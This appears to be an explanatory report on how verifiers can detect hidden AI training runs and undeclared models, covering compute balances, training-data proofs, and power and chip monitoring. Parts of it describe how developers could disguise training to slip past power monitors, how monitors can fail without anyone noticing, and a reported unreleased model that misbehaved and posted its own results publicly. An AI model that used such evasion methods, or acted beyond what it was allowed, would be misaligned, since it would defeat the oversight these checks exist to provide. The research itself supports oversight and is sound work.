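The direction of testing matters here too. If the verifier had started with the approvals and looked for a deployment to match each one, it would have found the late form and perhaps noticed that nobody deployed the earlier checkpoint. But it would have missed the researcher's model, which had no approval.

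### Models that went unreviewed or undisclosed

In the best-known case of a deployment without approval, Microsoft tested GPT-4 in its search engine, Bing, in India in late 2022, before the model's public release. According to the news outlet Madhyamam, which summarises a New Yorker investigation, the test bypassed a joint safety board that OpenAI and Microsoft had set up to review models before release. OpenAI had reportedly advised against the test. Tasha McCauley, an OpenAI director, heard about it informally after a board meeting at which the chief executive, Sam Altman, had not mentioned it.

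After Bing's chatbot had launched in the West, Al-Sibai reported signs of the earlier Indian test in *Microsoft Seems To Have Quietly Tested Bing AI in India Months Ago*. Outsiders could tell that a chatbot existed, but not which model it used. Microsoft first denied that it had used GPT-4 in India but later confirmed it.

A verifier who examined only OpenAI's internal endpoints might have missed this deployment, because a partner carried it out. The search for deployments has to include every company that holds a copy of the weights or can offer the model to its own customers. The developer's contracts and file transfer records would show which companies those are.

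In 2024, it was difficult to know which version of GPT-4o OpenAI would release. An OpenAI representative quoted in the Sun Journal said that time for testing was tight, so the company's leaders agreed to launch an earlier iteration, which the safety team had already tested, if tests of the new model revealed anything alarming. This was a sensible precaution, but it meant that the company had more than one candidate for release, each with its own test results.

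Developers usually publish test results in a system card, a document that accompanies a new model. If the developer ran some of those tests on an earlier checkpoint, even accurate results may not describe the model that customers use. A system card should therefore give the fingerprint of the checkpoint behind each result, or at least its date. Leaderboards have the same weakness. Singh and colleagues found no guarantee that the version of a model on Chatbot Arena's public leaderboard was the one its developer offered to customers.

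Chatbot Arena let a few favoured companies test many model variants privately and publish only the score they liked best. Singh and colleagues crawled about 5,800 of the site's comparisons between January and March 2025 and recorded the anonymous models' responses about their identity. They identified as many as 27 Meta variants under test in a single month before the release of Llama 4.

That is weaker evidence than a company's own files, because language models sometimes name the wrong developer. Several of the researchers also worked for Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard. The 27 variants may have been differently post-trained versions of very few base models, and the site's rules did not require Meta to publish them, so they are not 27 undeclared models in the legal sense. But the study suggests that outside testing services would be a useful source. A verifier could ask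 them for every alias that a developer submitted and have the developer match each one to a fingerprint.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) discloses a different kind of case. It gives more detail about the unreleased model that had posted its own benchmark results on the public internet. OpenAI designed the model to work on its own for very long periods. A limited group inside the company used it under monitoring, and it behaved in ways that the existing tests had not caught. OpenAI withdrew access, wrote new tests based on the failures, trained the model to remember its instructions better over long tasks, and added a monitor that reviews whole sequences of actions. OpenAI then restored limited access.

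For this model, a verifier would expect to find at least two deployment events with a withdrawal in between. The approval from before the withdrawal would not be valid for the second deployment, because OpenAI had since changed both the model and its safeguards. Even a model with a correct, dated approval for the exact checkpoint can be unsafe if the tests behind the approval were too narrow, and matching alone would not reveal this.

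OpenAI did not name the model or say when it withdrew and restored access, so outsiders cannot do this matching themselves. They did have one public trace, the model's post on the code-sharing site GitHub. OpenAI quickly closed the entry, but six later record-breaking submissions to the same programming contest cited it. There were probably many more traces inside the company. An OpenAI employee quoted by Transformer called the model "a well loved system", and it is hard to withdraw a popular tool without telling its users.

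### What internal auditors can add

An internal audit team checks a company's own controls and reports directly to its board. Such teams are standard in listed companies and banks. In *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) found little evidence that outside checks of AI developers yet extend beyond particular models and security certificates to how the whole organisation manages risk.

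Internal auditors are meant to have unrestricted access to company information. They can learn the code names, read a log before it expires and ask a researcher about an odd file on the day it appears. An outside verifier may need weeks to negotiate access to the same file. An internal team could also match deployments to approvals every night. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major models come out roughly every 110 days, so a verifier who visits once a year would typically find three new releases since the last visit.

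The work is also relatively cheap, because ordinary IT auditors can do most of it. Gomez and colleagues expect that testing a model's dangerous abilities will need scarce AI specialists, whereas IT auditors already have most of the skills to check access controls and logs. Someone with technical knowledge still has to judge the odd cases, such as whether a compressed copy came from a declared checkpoint.

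Internal auditors work for the company they are checking. Its managers can influence their pay and careers, and the auditors may own shares that would lose value if a release were delayed. XRB's standard treats employment by a company as a constant threat to an expert's objectivity. Reporting to the board helps only if the board is willing to challenge management, which is less likely when a founder dominates the company. The board also approves the audit plan, so it can leave internal models out.

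Companies could hire an outside firm to do the internal audit, but this spreads sensitive information more widely. Gomez and colleagues see advantages in a mixed arrangement, with a chief auditor inside the company and specialists from outside. The EU's voluntary code of practice requires signatories to assign responsibility for assurance about how they manage systemic risk, but does not specify who should do the work.

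An outside verifier can use the internal team's work without fully trusting it. The verifier could repeat the matching from the original logs for one randomly chosen month and see whether it finds the same mismatches. It should ask for every internal audit report on the subject, including drafts that managers rejected, and compare the audit plan with the list of models to see which models the auditors never examined. If the internal team matches deployments every night, the software could also send each result to the verifier immediately, before anyone in the company has time to explain away or delete a mismatch.

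## Accounting for the compute in known data centres

A developer can keep a training run out of its job scheduler and model registry, but the run still needs chips, and chips training an undeclared model cannot do declared work at the same time. Compute accounting relies on this. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes its goal as showing that too few unverified chip-hours remain for a violation. A chip-hour is one chip available for one hour.

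### Drawing up the balance

The verifier starts by counting the chips in each declared building and noting when they arrived and left. Multiplying chips by hours gives the total available. The developer then lists its workloads, which are the jobs its chips ran, with the chip-hours each one took. It also lists the hours when chips stood idle. The verifier checks a sample of these entries, corrects the figures where necessary, and calculates

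U = C − I − W.

The verifier starts with C, the total number of chip-hours available, then subtracts I, the chip-hours during which chips were off, broken or idle, and W, the chip-hours the verifier estimates the declared workloads needed. The remainder, U, is unexplained. If U plus its margin of error is smaller than the number of chip-hours a hidden run would need, then no such run could have taken place in these data centres.

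The invented developer's 500,000 chips have 4.38 billion chip-hours in a year, and each chip-hour yields 1.44 × 10^18 operations. A hidden run of 10^26 operations therefore takes about 69 million chip-hours, or about 32,000 chips for 90 days. The year's balance might look like this (all the entries are made up):

| Entry | Million chip-hours |
|---|---:|
| Available | 4,380 |
| Off, broken or idle | 260 |
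| Serving customers and staff | 1,700 |
| Final training runs | 350 |
| Experiments and failed runs | 1,500 |
| Synthetic data and tests | 450 |
| Unexplained | 120 |

The unexplained 120 million chip-hours would be enough for 1.7 hidden runs. If the developer then produces error reports attributing 85 million of them to jobs that crashed before anyone listed them, the remaining 35 million would be enough for only half a run. But a developer could also report a hidden run as crashed jobs, so the verifier has to check the late explanations at least as carefully as the original list. The verifier also has to check the idle hours, for example against power meters.

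The remainder can also be negative. If the declared work needed more chip-hours than the declared chips could provide, the developer either exaggerated some of the work or did it on chips it has not declared.

### Why chip-hours give a tighter balance than operations

The verifier could also draw up the balance in operations, the unit the law uses to measure training runs. But the invented developer's yearly total of 6.3 × 10^27 operations assumes a utilisation of exactly 40%. If the verifier knows only that utilisation was between 35% and 45%, the total could be off by up to 7.9 × 10^26 operations in either direction, which is enough to hide nearly eight runs of 10^26 operations each.

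Real utilisation is harder to estimate than this. Baker and colleagues report that it ranges from below 1% to around 90%, depending on the workload, hardware and software. It can vary even within one well-run job. When Meta trained Llama 3, throughput varied by 1–2% with the time of day, which is about the same as the hidden run's share of the year's total.

The number of available chip-hours does not depend on utilisation at all. Chip-hours are also the industry's usual unit for billing, so good records probably exist already. Utilisation still matters for W, but the verifier can now estimate it separately for each workload:

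chip-hours needed = declared operations / (peak operations per hour × utilisation).

Suppose the final training run in the table used 5 × 10^26 operations. At 40% utilisation, it needed 347 million chip-hours. If the verifier reruns part of it and finds that utilisation was between 39% and 41%, the chip-hour figure could be off by about 9 million in either direction, or an eighth of the chip-hours in a hidden run.

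A developer could cheat by giving the verifier slow code and keeping a faster version. If the faster code reached 50% utilisation, the run took only 278 million chip-hours, and the 69 million saved are enough for a hidden run. To prevent this, Baker and colleagues suggest that the verifier assume a high utilisation, close to the best that anyone achieves in practice. But an honest developer with less efficient code will then have hours it can't account for. They propose that the verifier could help such a developer improve its code, but a company may not want a regulator's engineers to do that.

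### Checking that declared work took place

A false entry in the list of workloads can hide a run as effectively as a missing one. The basic check is partial re-execution, in which the verifier reruns randomly chosen pieces of a declared job and compares the results. A piece is the stretch between two neighbouring checkpoints for training, or a sample of the prompts for inference, where a finished model answers prompts.

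Partial re-execution shows that the declared inputs lead to the declared outputs, but the developer could still have made up both afterwards. Proof-of-learning addresses this problem for training. Researchers first proposed it to settle who owns a model. Whoever trained the model should be able to produce a full transcript of the training, with data, code and checkpoints, and faking one should take more compute than a thief is willing to use. Proof-of-learning therefore aims to show that somebody used the compute, and it only has to detect fakes made with less compute than the original run.

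Proof-of-training-data sets a higher standard, because the developer did train the model and may have plenty of compute to use to fabricate a false training record. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) defines it as a procedure that convinces a verifier of which data produced a set of weights. In their protocol, the developer derives the random starting weights and the order of the data from a digital fingerprint of the dataset. Changing one example changes both, so it should be very hard to find a different dataset that appears to lead to the same model.

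They also found a test that takes so little compute that the verifier can apply it to every stretch of training. For a short time after training on an example, a language model predicts it better than other text of the same kind. If a checkpoint doesn't show this effect on the data that supposedly came just before it, the checkpoint is probably fake. The verifier needs only about 1% of the data for this test, and the new tests use 1.3% as much compute as the original training.

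The main experiments used GPT-2, a small model with 124 million weights, and simulated several kinds of cheating. In one, the developer joined the start of one run to the end of another to hide what happened before the join. The weights changed abruptly at the join, and the model showed no memorisation of the earlier data. In another, the developer secretly trained on extra data. The memorisation test could not reveal this, because the verifier doesn't know which data to test for, but rerunning the affected part of the training did reveal it.

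Whether the verifier reruns an altered stretch is partly luck, as it is with unreviewed checkpoints. Rerunning 20 of 100 stretches at random has a 90% chance of including at least one of ten altered stretches, but only a 20% chance of including a single altered one. Large additions cause an unusually big change in the weights, which the verifier can use to choose where to look, but Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud concede that a modest addition to a few stretches would go undetected. This is tolerable for compute accounting, because a modest addition uses little compute.

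A more important limitation is that the procedure does not cover reinforcement learning. The model generates its own training data during reinforcement learning, so the developer cannot fix the order of the data in advance. Baker and colleagues think the verifier might instead check how the developer generated the data. The invented developer would then have weaker evidence for the 3 × 10^25 operations of reinforcement learning on its large model than for the pre-training.

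*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes a newer system that records evidence during training. It computes a short fingerprint of the weights at every update and replays a random 1% of the updates. On a model with two billion weights, this made training at most 19% slower. A 19% slowdown would add 13 million chip-hours to a run of 10^26 operations by the invented developer. The practical version also assumes that the developer cannot alter or imitate a protected program running on its own machines, which is a strong assumption if the developer is suspected of cheating.

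Cryptographic proofs would avoid that kind of trust, but they are still far too slow for large models. Liu and Sharma cite a method that takes just under a second per update for a model with ten million weights. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) says the natural place to start is fine-tuning that changes only a small add-on to a fixed model.

Developers won't want to hand their weights and data to a verifier. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) suggests that the verifier receive only fingerprints of them, and that the reruns take place on a cluster that both sides trust, with no outside connection and no permanent storage. Scher and Thiergart call such shared infrastructure "a tall order". They were thinking of rival states, but a regulator and a company in the same country may find it easier to agree on a cluster.

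### Reruns that do not match

Even an honest rerun rarely gives exactly the same numbers. Computers round their results, so the order in which they add numbers can change the answer. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds back to 1,000, and adding another 4 changes nothing. But adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,008 rounds to 1,010. Graphics chips often add numbers in whatever order the numbers become available, and over a long run the differences build up until no two runs end with the same weights.

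The verifier can allow for this by comparing short stretches of training and setting a tolerance. One measure of error is the distance between the final weights of the original run and the rerun, divided by the average distance the two runs moved from their shared starting point. If both runs moved the weights by about 10 units and ended 0.5 units apart, the error is 5%. The verifier can rerun honest work several times to learn how large the error normally is. Widening the tolerance reduces false alarms but leaves more room for cheating.

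Inference is easier to repeat exactly. Baker and colleagues list six causes of variation and a remedy for each. The remedies include recording the random numbers, using whole-number arithmetic, and rerunning a whole batch of prompts together, because in some models the other prompts in a batch can affect the answer. The researchers consider exact repetition feasible, but a developer would have to set up its systems for it beforehand.

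### Work that used less compute than declared

A rerun can match perfectly and still mislead the verifier about the amount of compute. A developer that wants spare chip-hours could

- list the same job several times but run it once,
- declare code full of pointless calculations and leave them out of the real run, or
- declare answers from a large model when a cheaper method could predict most of them.

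The verifier can search for near-duplicate jobs and ask for the large model's intermediate results as well as its answers. Baker and colleagues expect pointless calculations to be the hardest to catch, because somebody has to read the code and judge which steps are necessary.

Some repetition is normal. To save memory, developers often discard intermediate results during training and recalculate them later, so the chips perform more operations than the model strictly needs. Suppose a developer says that its run of 5 × 10^26 operations took 6 × 10^26 on the chips for this reason. If it actually stored the results, it has 10^26 operations left for a hidden run. One remedy is to limit how much repetition a developer may claim. Banning repetition completely would make training considerably less efficient.

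### Why the remainder is so large

Final training runs are the best-documented use of a developer's compute, but they account for only a small part of it. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026), a study for the research group Epoch AI, estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, of which 9.6% went on the final runs behind released models. The share was 22.6% at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai, two Chinese companies whose stock-market filings disclosed their spending. The rest went on experiments, synthetic data and models the companies never released.

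These estimates are rough. Denain and Wu had to assume rental prices and utilisation, and about 40% of MiniMax's training total comes from one video model whose cost is uncertain. The estimates also measure spending rather than operations. Experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than final runs, so final runs probably account for a larger share of operations than of spending. But spending is the better guide for a balance in chip-hours, because companies rent chips by the hour.

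Unreleased models are difficult for a verifier because an undeclared one would fall in the same category as thousands of legitimate experiments. The figures cover spending up to September 2025 at the latest, and the amounts have since grown. Epoch AI projected that OpenAI would spend about $9 billion on research compute in 2025, and puts the company's commitments for all compute in 2026 at roughly $50 billion, about three times its total compute budget for 2025. OpenAI reports that its researchers each ran more experiments in August 2026 than in any month since it began counting in January 2025.

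The verifier can ignore many of these experiments because they are tiny. *Environmental Footprint of GenAI Research* (2026) analyses the runs behind Moshi, a speech model. Excluding those for its language model, 42% of the runs used less than one day on one chip, and together these small runs used a negligible amount of compute. But a size limit that works for pre-training may not work for post-training. Runs of more than five chip-years made up 43% of Moshi's pre-training compute, whereas runs of less than one chip-year made up 60% of its post-training compute.

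Sampling chip-hours is more efficient than sampling jobs. The verifier picks a chip and an hour at random and asks the developer to show what that chip was doing. A hidden run of 10^26 operations occupies 1.6% of the invented developer's chip-hours, so 188 random picks have a 95% chance of hitting it at least once, however many small experiments the developer also ran. As with the checkpoint files, the developer must hand over fingerprints of its logs before the verifier draws the sample. The check could still fail, because a developer that passes off the hidden run as an experiment once may be able to do so every time. The verifier should therefore rerun part of the work behind each pick wherever it can.

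Inference is also difficult to verify because the evidence belongs to customers. To check that a model answered a billion prompts, the verifier needs some of those prompts, and some companies promise business customers not to keep them. The developer could fingerprint all the prompts and store the prompts for a few days while the verifier picks a small sample from the fingerprints. Baker and colleagues estimate that storage would add only about 0.01% to the cost of inference, so privacy is a much bigger obstacle than money.

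### What nuclear accounting can and cannot teach

Nuclear inspectors have used a similar balance for decades. They take the material a plant held at the start of a period, add what came in, and subtract what went out and what remains at the end. The result is called "material unaccounted for". It is almost never zero, because scales and chemical tests are imprecise and some material sticks to the pipes. Inspectors therefore compare it with the measurement error they expect.

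Suppose a plant starts with 500 kilograms of plutonium, receives 8,000, ships 7,900 and has 570 at the end. Thirty kilograms are missing, nearly four times the 8 kilograms defined as one significant quantity. If the balance has a standard error of 80 kilograms, measurement error could easily produce a gap that size. With a 5% false alarm rate, inspectors have a 95% chance of detecting a loss only if it is at least about 3.3 times the standard error, or 264 kilograms.

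By the same arithmetic, a compute balance can detect a hidden run of 69 million chip-hours equally reliably only if its standard error is no more than 21 million, which is 0.5% of the invented developer's compute for the year. Serving customers takes 1,700 million chip-hours in the table, so a 5% error in that entry would be 85 million. Even if the training figures are perfect, the balance is therefore unlikely to reveal one such run until the verifier can check inference to much better than 5%.

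The comparison fails in an important way, because plutonium still exists after someone diverts it, while chip-hours are gone once they are used. Inspectors who doubt a plutonium balance can have the plant measure its stock again. Baker and colleagues note that the IAEA does this, although it is slow and expensive. A verifier can recount chips, but can establish what they were doing last March only if someone recorded it at the time.

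Inspectors can also weigh a container without asking the operator what it is for, but no instrument shows how much compute a workload needed, so the verifier has to work it out from the developer's own code. Relying on that code also makes the errors less random. A developer that secretly makes its software 5% faster gains spare computing hours every day, and these add up over the year instead of cancelling out.

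### Cloud providers as a second set of books

When a developer rents chips, the cloud provider keeps its own records of them. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes that providers calculate each customer's compute as

peak operations per second × utilisation × active seconds × number of chips.

The provider would add up all the customer's jobs, compare the result with the chip-hours it billed, and report twice a year to the Bureau of Industry and Security, the American export-control agency, or to approved auditors. The proposal is meant for enforcing export rules, but the same report would help check a developer's declaration.

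Suppose the invented developer rents 100,000 of its 500,000 chips. The provider bills it for 876 million chip-hours, but the developer's declaration accounts for only 800 million. The missing 76 million would be enough for a run of 1.1 × 10^26 operations. However, the developer may have reserved those hours and not used them, since customers often pay for reserved chips even when they are idle. The bills confirm how many chip-hours were available, but the verifier needs other records to find out what the developer did with them.

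Providers know which chips a customer has, for how long, and whether fast connections link them, all without reading the customer's code or data. Many also record power use and network traffic to maintain their machines, and some monitor how busy each chip is. Tens of thousands of connected chips running at a steady rate for weeks, with little traffic to the internet, look much more like a large training run than a chatbot service. The provider cannot normally see which model the customer is training or on what data.

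Software can use such records to classify workloads, and in one set of tests it distinguished ten types of AI model with 95% accuracy. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that nobody has systematically tested such methods on customers who disguise their work. A 5% error rate would also produce many false reports if a provider used the software on every job.

A customer can divide a run among several providers so that none of them sees anything unusual. The verifier should add up the compute reported by all of them, and check how many chips the customer used at once as well as the yearly total. For example, a customer that trains a model at three providers in turn, using 4 × 10^25 operations at each, stays below 10^26 at every provider but uses 1.2 × 10^26 in total.

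How reliable a cloud provider's records are also depends on who owns the provider. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI owned hardly any AI chips in 2024, so almost all its compute should have appeared in other companies' records. SpaceX, which develops its own AI models, now rents chips to Anthropic and Google and has little reason to help a competitor hide its compute use. But Google also trains models in its own data centres. No other company keeps records of how those chips are used, so a verifier needs measurements that do not come from the developer.

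## Measuring data centres from outside the developer's control

AI chips report their own power draw, temperature and memory use, and data centres routinely collect these readings using software that the developer runs. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) warn in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* that the developer could forge the readings, and that better analysis would not solve this problem.

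The developer can't edit the readings from a meter on the cable into the building, provided the verifier owns the meter and can tell whether anyone has tampered with it. The developer still decides what the chips do.

### How training differs from serving users

When thousands of chips train one model, they work in step. Each chip processes its share of the data, and then they all exchange results to make the same update to the weights. No chip can start the next step until the slowest has finished. The chips draw about 30% less power while they exchange results than while they calculate. Each cycle takes roughly a second, so the power draw of the whole hall rises and falls about once a second.

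Serving users looks different from training because requests arrive at different times. The software adds and removes requests at every step, so power draw rises and falls irregularly. Most models also fit on a fairly small group of chips, and separate groups have little to send each other. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) reports that training on a piece of text takes about three times as much energy as running the finished model on it.

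### Finding the rhythm in a hall's power

Kimpson and colleagues developed a method that detects this rhythm from a single meter. Companies keep most measurements from real data centres secret, so the team simulated a data hall. One large job had 90% of the peak power for AI work, and four small training runs and four fine-tuning jobs shared the rest. The method had to determine from five minutes of readings whether the large job was training a model or serving users.

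The rhythm is hard to follow because it drifts. A hot chip or a congested network connection can slow the whole run for seconds or hours. A simple test for a fixed rhythm detected 98% of the simulated runs without drift, but only 59% of those with a small drift and 23% of those with a larger one.

The researchers therefore borrowed a tracking method from sonar and the search for gravitational waves. It cuts the five minutes into 36 overlapping frames of 16 seconds. In each frame, it measures how strongly the power oscillates at 23 frequencies between 0.3 and 1.7 cycles per second, compared with the typical strength in that frame. It then picks one frequency per frame to get the highest possible

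score = (sum of signal strengths − sum of frequency jumps) / number of frames.

Strength is measured on a logarithmic scale. The path loses one point when it moves to the neighbouring frequency, the same as if the signal were 2.7 times weaker. It can therefore follow a slow drift, but loses points if it hops between random peaks. In one example, a hall that was serving users scored 0.73, below the alarm threshold of about 0.91.

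With the threshold set for a 1% false-alarm rate, the method caught every run at moderate drift and 96% at the largest drift tested. The meter has to take at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. At one reading a second, detection fell to 33%, and half-hourly billing data would be useless. Meters that filter out fast changes before taking a reading would need about 3.4 readings a second.

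These results depend on how realistic the simulation is. The simulation of training follows published measurements, but the researchers devised the simulation of serving users themselves and have not checked it against real power readings. The method also covers only synchronised training whose rhythm falls within the range it searches.

More importantly, the meter detects a regular schedule, which loads other than training can also have. The researchers simulated five loads that involved no training, including a non-AI program with a similar cycle and a service that receives requests at regular intervals. Their classifiers, which used the tracking score and other features, labelled each one as training at least 97% of the time.

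The method is most useful in halls that supposedly only serve users. In a hall that openly trains models, the rhythm will be there anyway, so the meter cannot show whether it comes from a declared run. In the earlier example, serving took up 39% of the invented developer's chip-hours. If the developer declared what each hall is for and kept training out of the serving halls, the verifier could rely on meters in those halls and concentrate its reruns and random checks on the others.

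### When the developer disguises the training

The researchers also tested eight ways of disguising a run, at 46 settings in total. The tracking method still caught at least 95% of runs at 43 of those settings. Only one kind of disguise hid more than a quarter of the five-minute readings.

They tested two forms of that disguise on 200 simulated runs each, watching every run for a full day:

| | First form | Second form |
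|---|---:|---:|
| Five-minute readings that escaped detection | 55% | 73% |
| Runs caught within an hour | 68% | 44% |
| Runs caught within six hours | 100% | 75% |
| Runs caught within a day | 100% | 87% |
| Extra compute to train an equally good model | 267% | 93% |

The second form is the bigger problem because it hides more and needs less extra compute. But the invented developer would still need about 134 million chip-hours, instead of 69 million, to match an ordinary run of 10^26 operations. A developer that hides a run from the power meter therefore leaves a bigger gap in the compute balance.

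The overhead of disguising training at full scale is uncertain because the researchers measured it on a language model with only 30 million weights. Tuning the disguised training reduced the overhead from 93% to 81%, and a developer with more time might reduce it further.

A second day of monitoring would probably catch few of the runs that escaped on the first, rather than 87% of them. Of those 26 runs, 25 gave so little signal that the researchers would not expect this test to catch them however long it continued. If the verifier thought there was a 10% chance of an undisclosed run, a day of monitoring that detected nothing would reduce that to about 1.4%, but a month with the same result would reduce it little further.

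### Dealing with false alarms

A 1% false-alarm rate is far too high for continuous monitoring. A hundred halls produce 28,800 five-minute readings a day, so 1% would mean 288 false alarms daily.

Kimpson and colleagues therefore combine the readings into a running total for each hall. The total starts at 1, and each reading multiplies it by

1 / (2√p),

where p is the share of ordinary serving readings that look at least as much like training. A reading with p = 0.01 multiplies the total by 5, while a typical reading with p = 0.5 multiplies it by about 0.7. The alarm goes off when the total passes 1,000, which takes five readings in a row at p = 0.01.

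If the readings are independent, an innocent hall has at most a 0.1% chance of ever setting off the alarm, however long the test runs. But each quiet reading lowers the total, so a test that had already run for months would react very slowly to a new training run. The verifier can avoid this by restarting the test every day, at the price of more false alarms:

100 halls × 365 days × 0.001 ≈ 37 a year.

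In the simulation, the alarm went off on three of 2,000 days when there was nothing to detect. That is a rate of 0.15%, or 55 false alarms a year, with an uncertainty range of about 18 to 160.

These figures cover only alarms caused by chance. A single hall running a harmless job with a training-like rhythm every night could set off an alarm each time, ten times as many as chance would cause in all 100 halls. The developer should declare such jobs in advance.

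Many alarms could also be false, even with a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. If a disguised run were under way on one in every 1,000 hall-days, the test would raise an average of 0.87 correct alarms and about one false alarm over that period, so slightly more than half of all alarms would be false. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) compares an alarm to an anomaly in nuclear inspections, which leads to an investigation but does not show that anyone broke the rules.

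For each alarm, the verifier could

1. compare the rhythm with a list of those that the hall's equipment produces by itself, such as the power controls on some chips,
2. ask for the job records for that hall and those hours, and look for regular but permitted work, such as answering a large batch of test questions,
3. rerun part of the job that supposedly caused the alarm and see whether the meter shows the same rhythm, and
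4. visit the hall and measure individual chips if the first three steps don't explain the alarm.

A match in the first step should not end the investigation, because a training run could have the same rhythm as the equipment. If an alarm took one inspector two days on average, 37 alarms a year would take 74 working days. A regulator with a small technical team could manage this, but an office with a single adviser could not.

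### Why total power does not reveal total compute

A meter also records how much energy a hall used, but the same amount of energy can correspond to very different numbers of chip operations. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, tested this on Nvidia's A100 chip and found that the energy per operation ranged from 0.8 to 19.5 trillionths of a joule, depending mostly on the number format.

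The researchers calculated the most hidden computing that a power reading could not rule out, as a share of what the chip could do at full speed in its declared number format. In the worst case the share was 1.16, so the reading ruled out almost nothing. The share can exceed 1 because the chip is faster in some formats than in others. The 1.16 is a cautious upper limit, but the researchers also constructed a case in which the hidden share was 0.41.

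The limit fell to 0.059 under the strictest conditions, which included letting the verifier rerun the declared work. Even that limit would be too loose for the invented developer. Its chips could perform 1.6 × 10^28 operations a year at full speed, and 5.9% of that is enough for nine training runs at the reporting threshold.

### Measuring individual chips

Power readings from individual chips contain more detail than the total for a data hall. Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a current probe around the power cable of one Nvidia H200 chip and made 930 five-second recordings of 17 AI models and 25 other kinds of work. Their software distinguished between training, other AI work and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, including for models that were new to it.

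The 97% is for undisguised work. The researchers also tried four disguises, each of which slowed training by between 28% and 69% in the models where they measured the slowdown. After learning from three of the disguises, the software caught the fourth at least 99% of the time in three of the four cases. In the remaining case it caught the disguise between 48% and 88% of the time, and at least 98% of the time once the researchers added a rule aimed at the brief drop in power during a weight update.

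Rahman and Tajdari used readings taken once a second from the chips themselves. They ran 162 kinds of work on nine types of Nvidia chip and identified training with 98.2% accuracy. Over five rounds, they invented new ways to disguise training and then improved their detection software to catch them. In the last round, the disguises exploited knowledge of how the software worked. When tested on one of these disguises that it had not learned from, the improved software caught 43% to 87% of the training.

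The software's false-alarm rate was 3.06%. If all 500,000 of the invented developer's chips were doing work other than training, it would wrongly flag about 15,000 of them at any moment. A large training run needs thousands of chips for weeks, so the verifier could ignore brief alarms on scattered chips. But if the software misclassifies one kind of customer request, it may raise false alarms on thousands of chips at once.

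The software in both studies had to learn what training looks like. Kimpson instead recorded the current of a chip doing its declared work and had the monitor flag anything that differed from it. The monitor caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among customer requests, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. On 500,000 chips, that rate would mean about 57,000 false alarms an hour, although a single alarm is a very weak basis for an estimate. The test also used only one chip and one small model.

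Such a monitor can fail without anyone noticing. With one badly chosen set of recordings, the monitor raised no alarms on declared work but missed all 188 hidden episodes. Testing it on known training exposed the fault, because it flagged only 0.17% of that training instead of 100%. Monitors therefore need this kind of test, as do searches of the safety logs.

The verifier should test the monitor on work that resembles the hidden work they are worried about. Training run on its own is too easy a test, because some faulty monitors catch it but miss training mixed with other work. The verifier should also supervise the original recordings and spread them over several days. In a rough check, a monitor that relied on recordings from a single session flagged 29% of the same declared work on other days.

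### Network taps, speed limits and reports from chips

Power readings cannot show which model a chip is training. Baker and colleagues describe network taps, devices that copy the data passing between chips so that the verifier can compare it with the declared work. The comparison could in principle reveal an undeclared job. The data may include parts of the model, so the analysis, like the reruns, should be done on a trusted cluster. A simpler tap could measure the volume of data without reading it and still reveal heavy traffic between groups of chips that supposedly serve users separately.

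The verifier could also limit the speed of the connections between groups of chips, so that no large training run can spread across them. Suppose the invented developer divides its serving chips into groups of 1,000. One group alone would need almost eight years to perform 10^26 operations. To train together, the groups would have to exchange their results at every step. For a model with a trillion weights, each exchange could be 2 terabytes, which would take more than four hours over a connection of one gigabit per second. The same connection could still carry about 30,000 short text answers a second.

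This limit prevents a large run instead of detecting it, so it causes no false alarms. But the right limit depends on how much data training has to exchange, so the verifier would need to lower it as training methods come to exchange less. It would also inconvenience an honest developer that wants to switch chips from serving to training at short notice.

| Method | What it would show | What the verifier must trust | How ready it is |
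|---|---|---|---|
| Power meter for a hall | Whether many chips share a training-like rhythm | Its own meter, and the plan of the hall's wiring | Tested in simulation |
| Probe on a chip's power cable | Whether that chip does undeclared work | Its own probe, and the recordings of declared work | Tested on one chip |
| Network tap | Whether the data exchanged fits the declared work | The tap and the cluster that analyses the data | Needs new devices and methods of analysis |
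| Speed limit between groups | That no large run spans the groups | That there are no other cables, and that only the verifier can lift the limit | Ordinary equipment can limit speeds, but the verifier must inspect and seal it |
| Reports from chips | What each chip did, hour by hour | The chip's maker and its security features | Some features exist, but serious security problems remain |

Some data centres may install batteries to smooth their demand for the grid's benefit. A meter on the grid's side of the batteries could miss the rhythm in the chips' power use, so the verifier should put it on the chips' side. *How to Catch a GPU* points out that a verifier without access to the site depends on the electricity company's cooperation.

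Reports from the chips could eventually be the best evidence that nothing is missing. Baker and colleagues expect them to leave the smallest margin of error. If every chip kept an unbroken log, the verifier could account for every hour, and any gap would need an explanation. But Rahman and Tajdari list three requirements for such a system: the developer must be unable to change the readings inside the chip, the chip must sign them so that nobody can replace them on the way to the verifier, and the chip must check that the monitoring software is genuine. Baker and colleagues warn that developers may have to replace chips that are not secure enough.

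The readings available today are more useful for the 100,000 chips that the hypothetical developer rents, because the cloud provider can collect them. The developer can still disguise its work on those chips, but it has much less opportunity to forge the readings.

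## Looking for compute that was never declared

Meters, reruns and random checks only work in buildings that the verifier knows about. The invented developer could train a model with 10^26 operations in 90 days on 32,000 chips that appear nowhere in its declaration. It could rent the chips from a cloud provider, use a partner's or subsidiary's site, set them apart inside a declared data centre, keep them in a building the verifier has never heard of, or spread them over many small sites. Each possibility leaves different records, and not every verifier can get those records.

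| Where the chips are | What a regulator can do, given the legal powers | What an auditor can do under contract | What a private researcher can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rented from a cloud provider | Demand customer records from providers | Trace payments and write to the providers | Read announcements of large deals |
| A partner's or subsidiary's site | Demand contracts and inspect the site | Read contracts and the group's accounts | Search company registers and stock-market filings |
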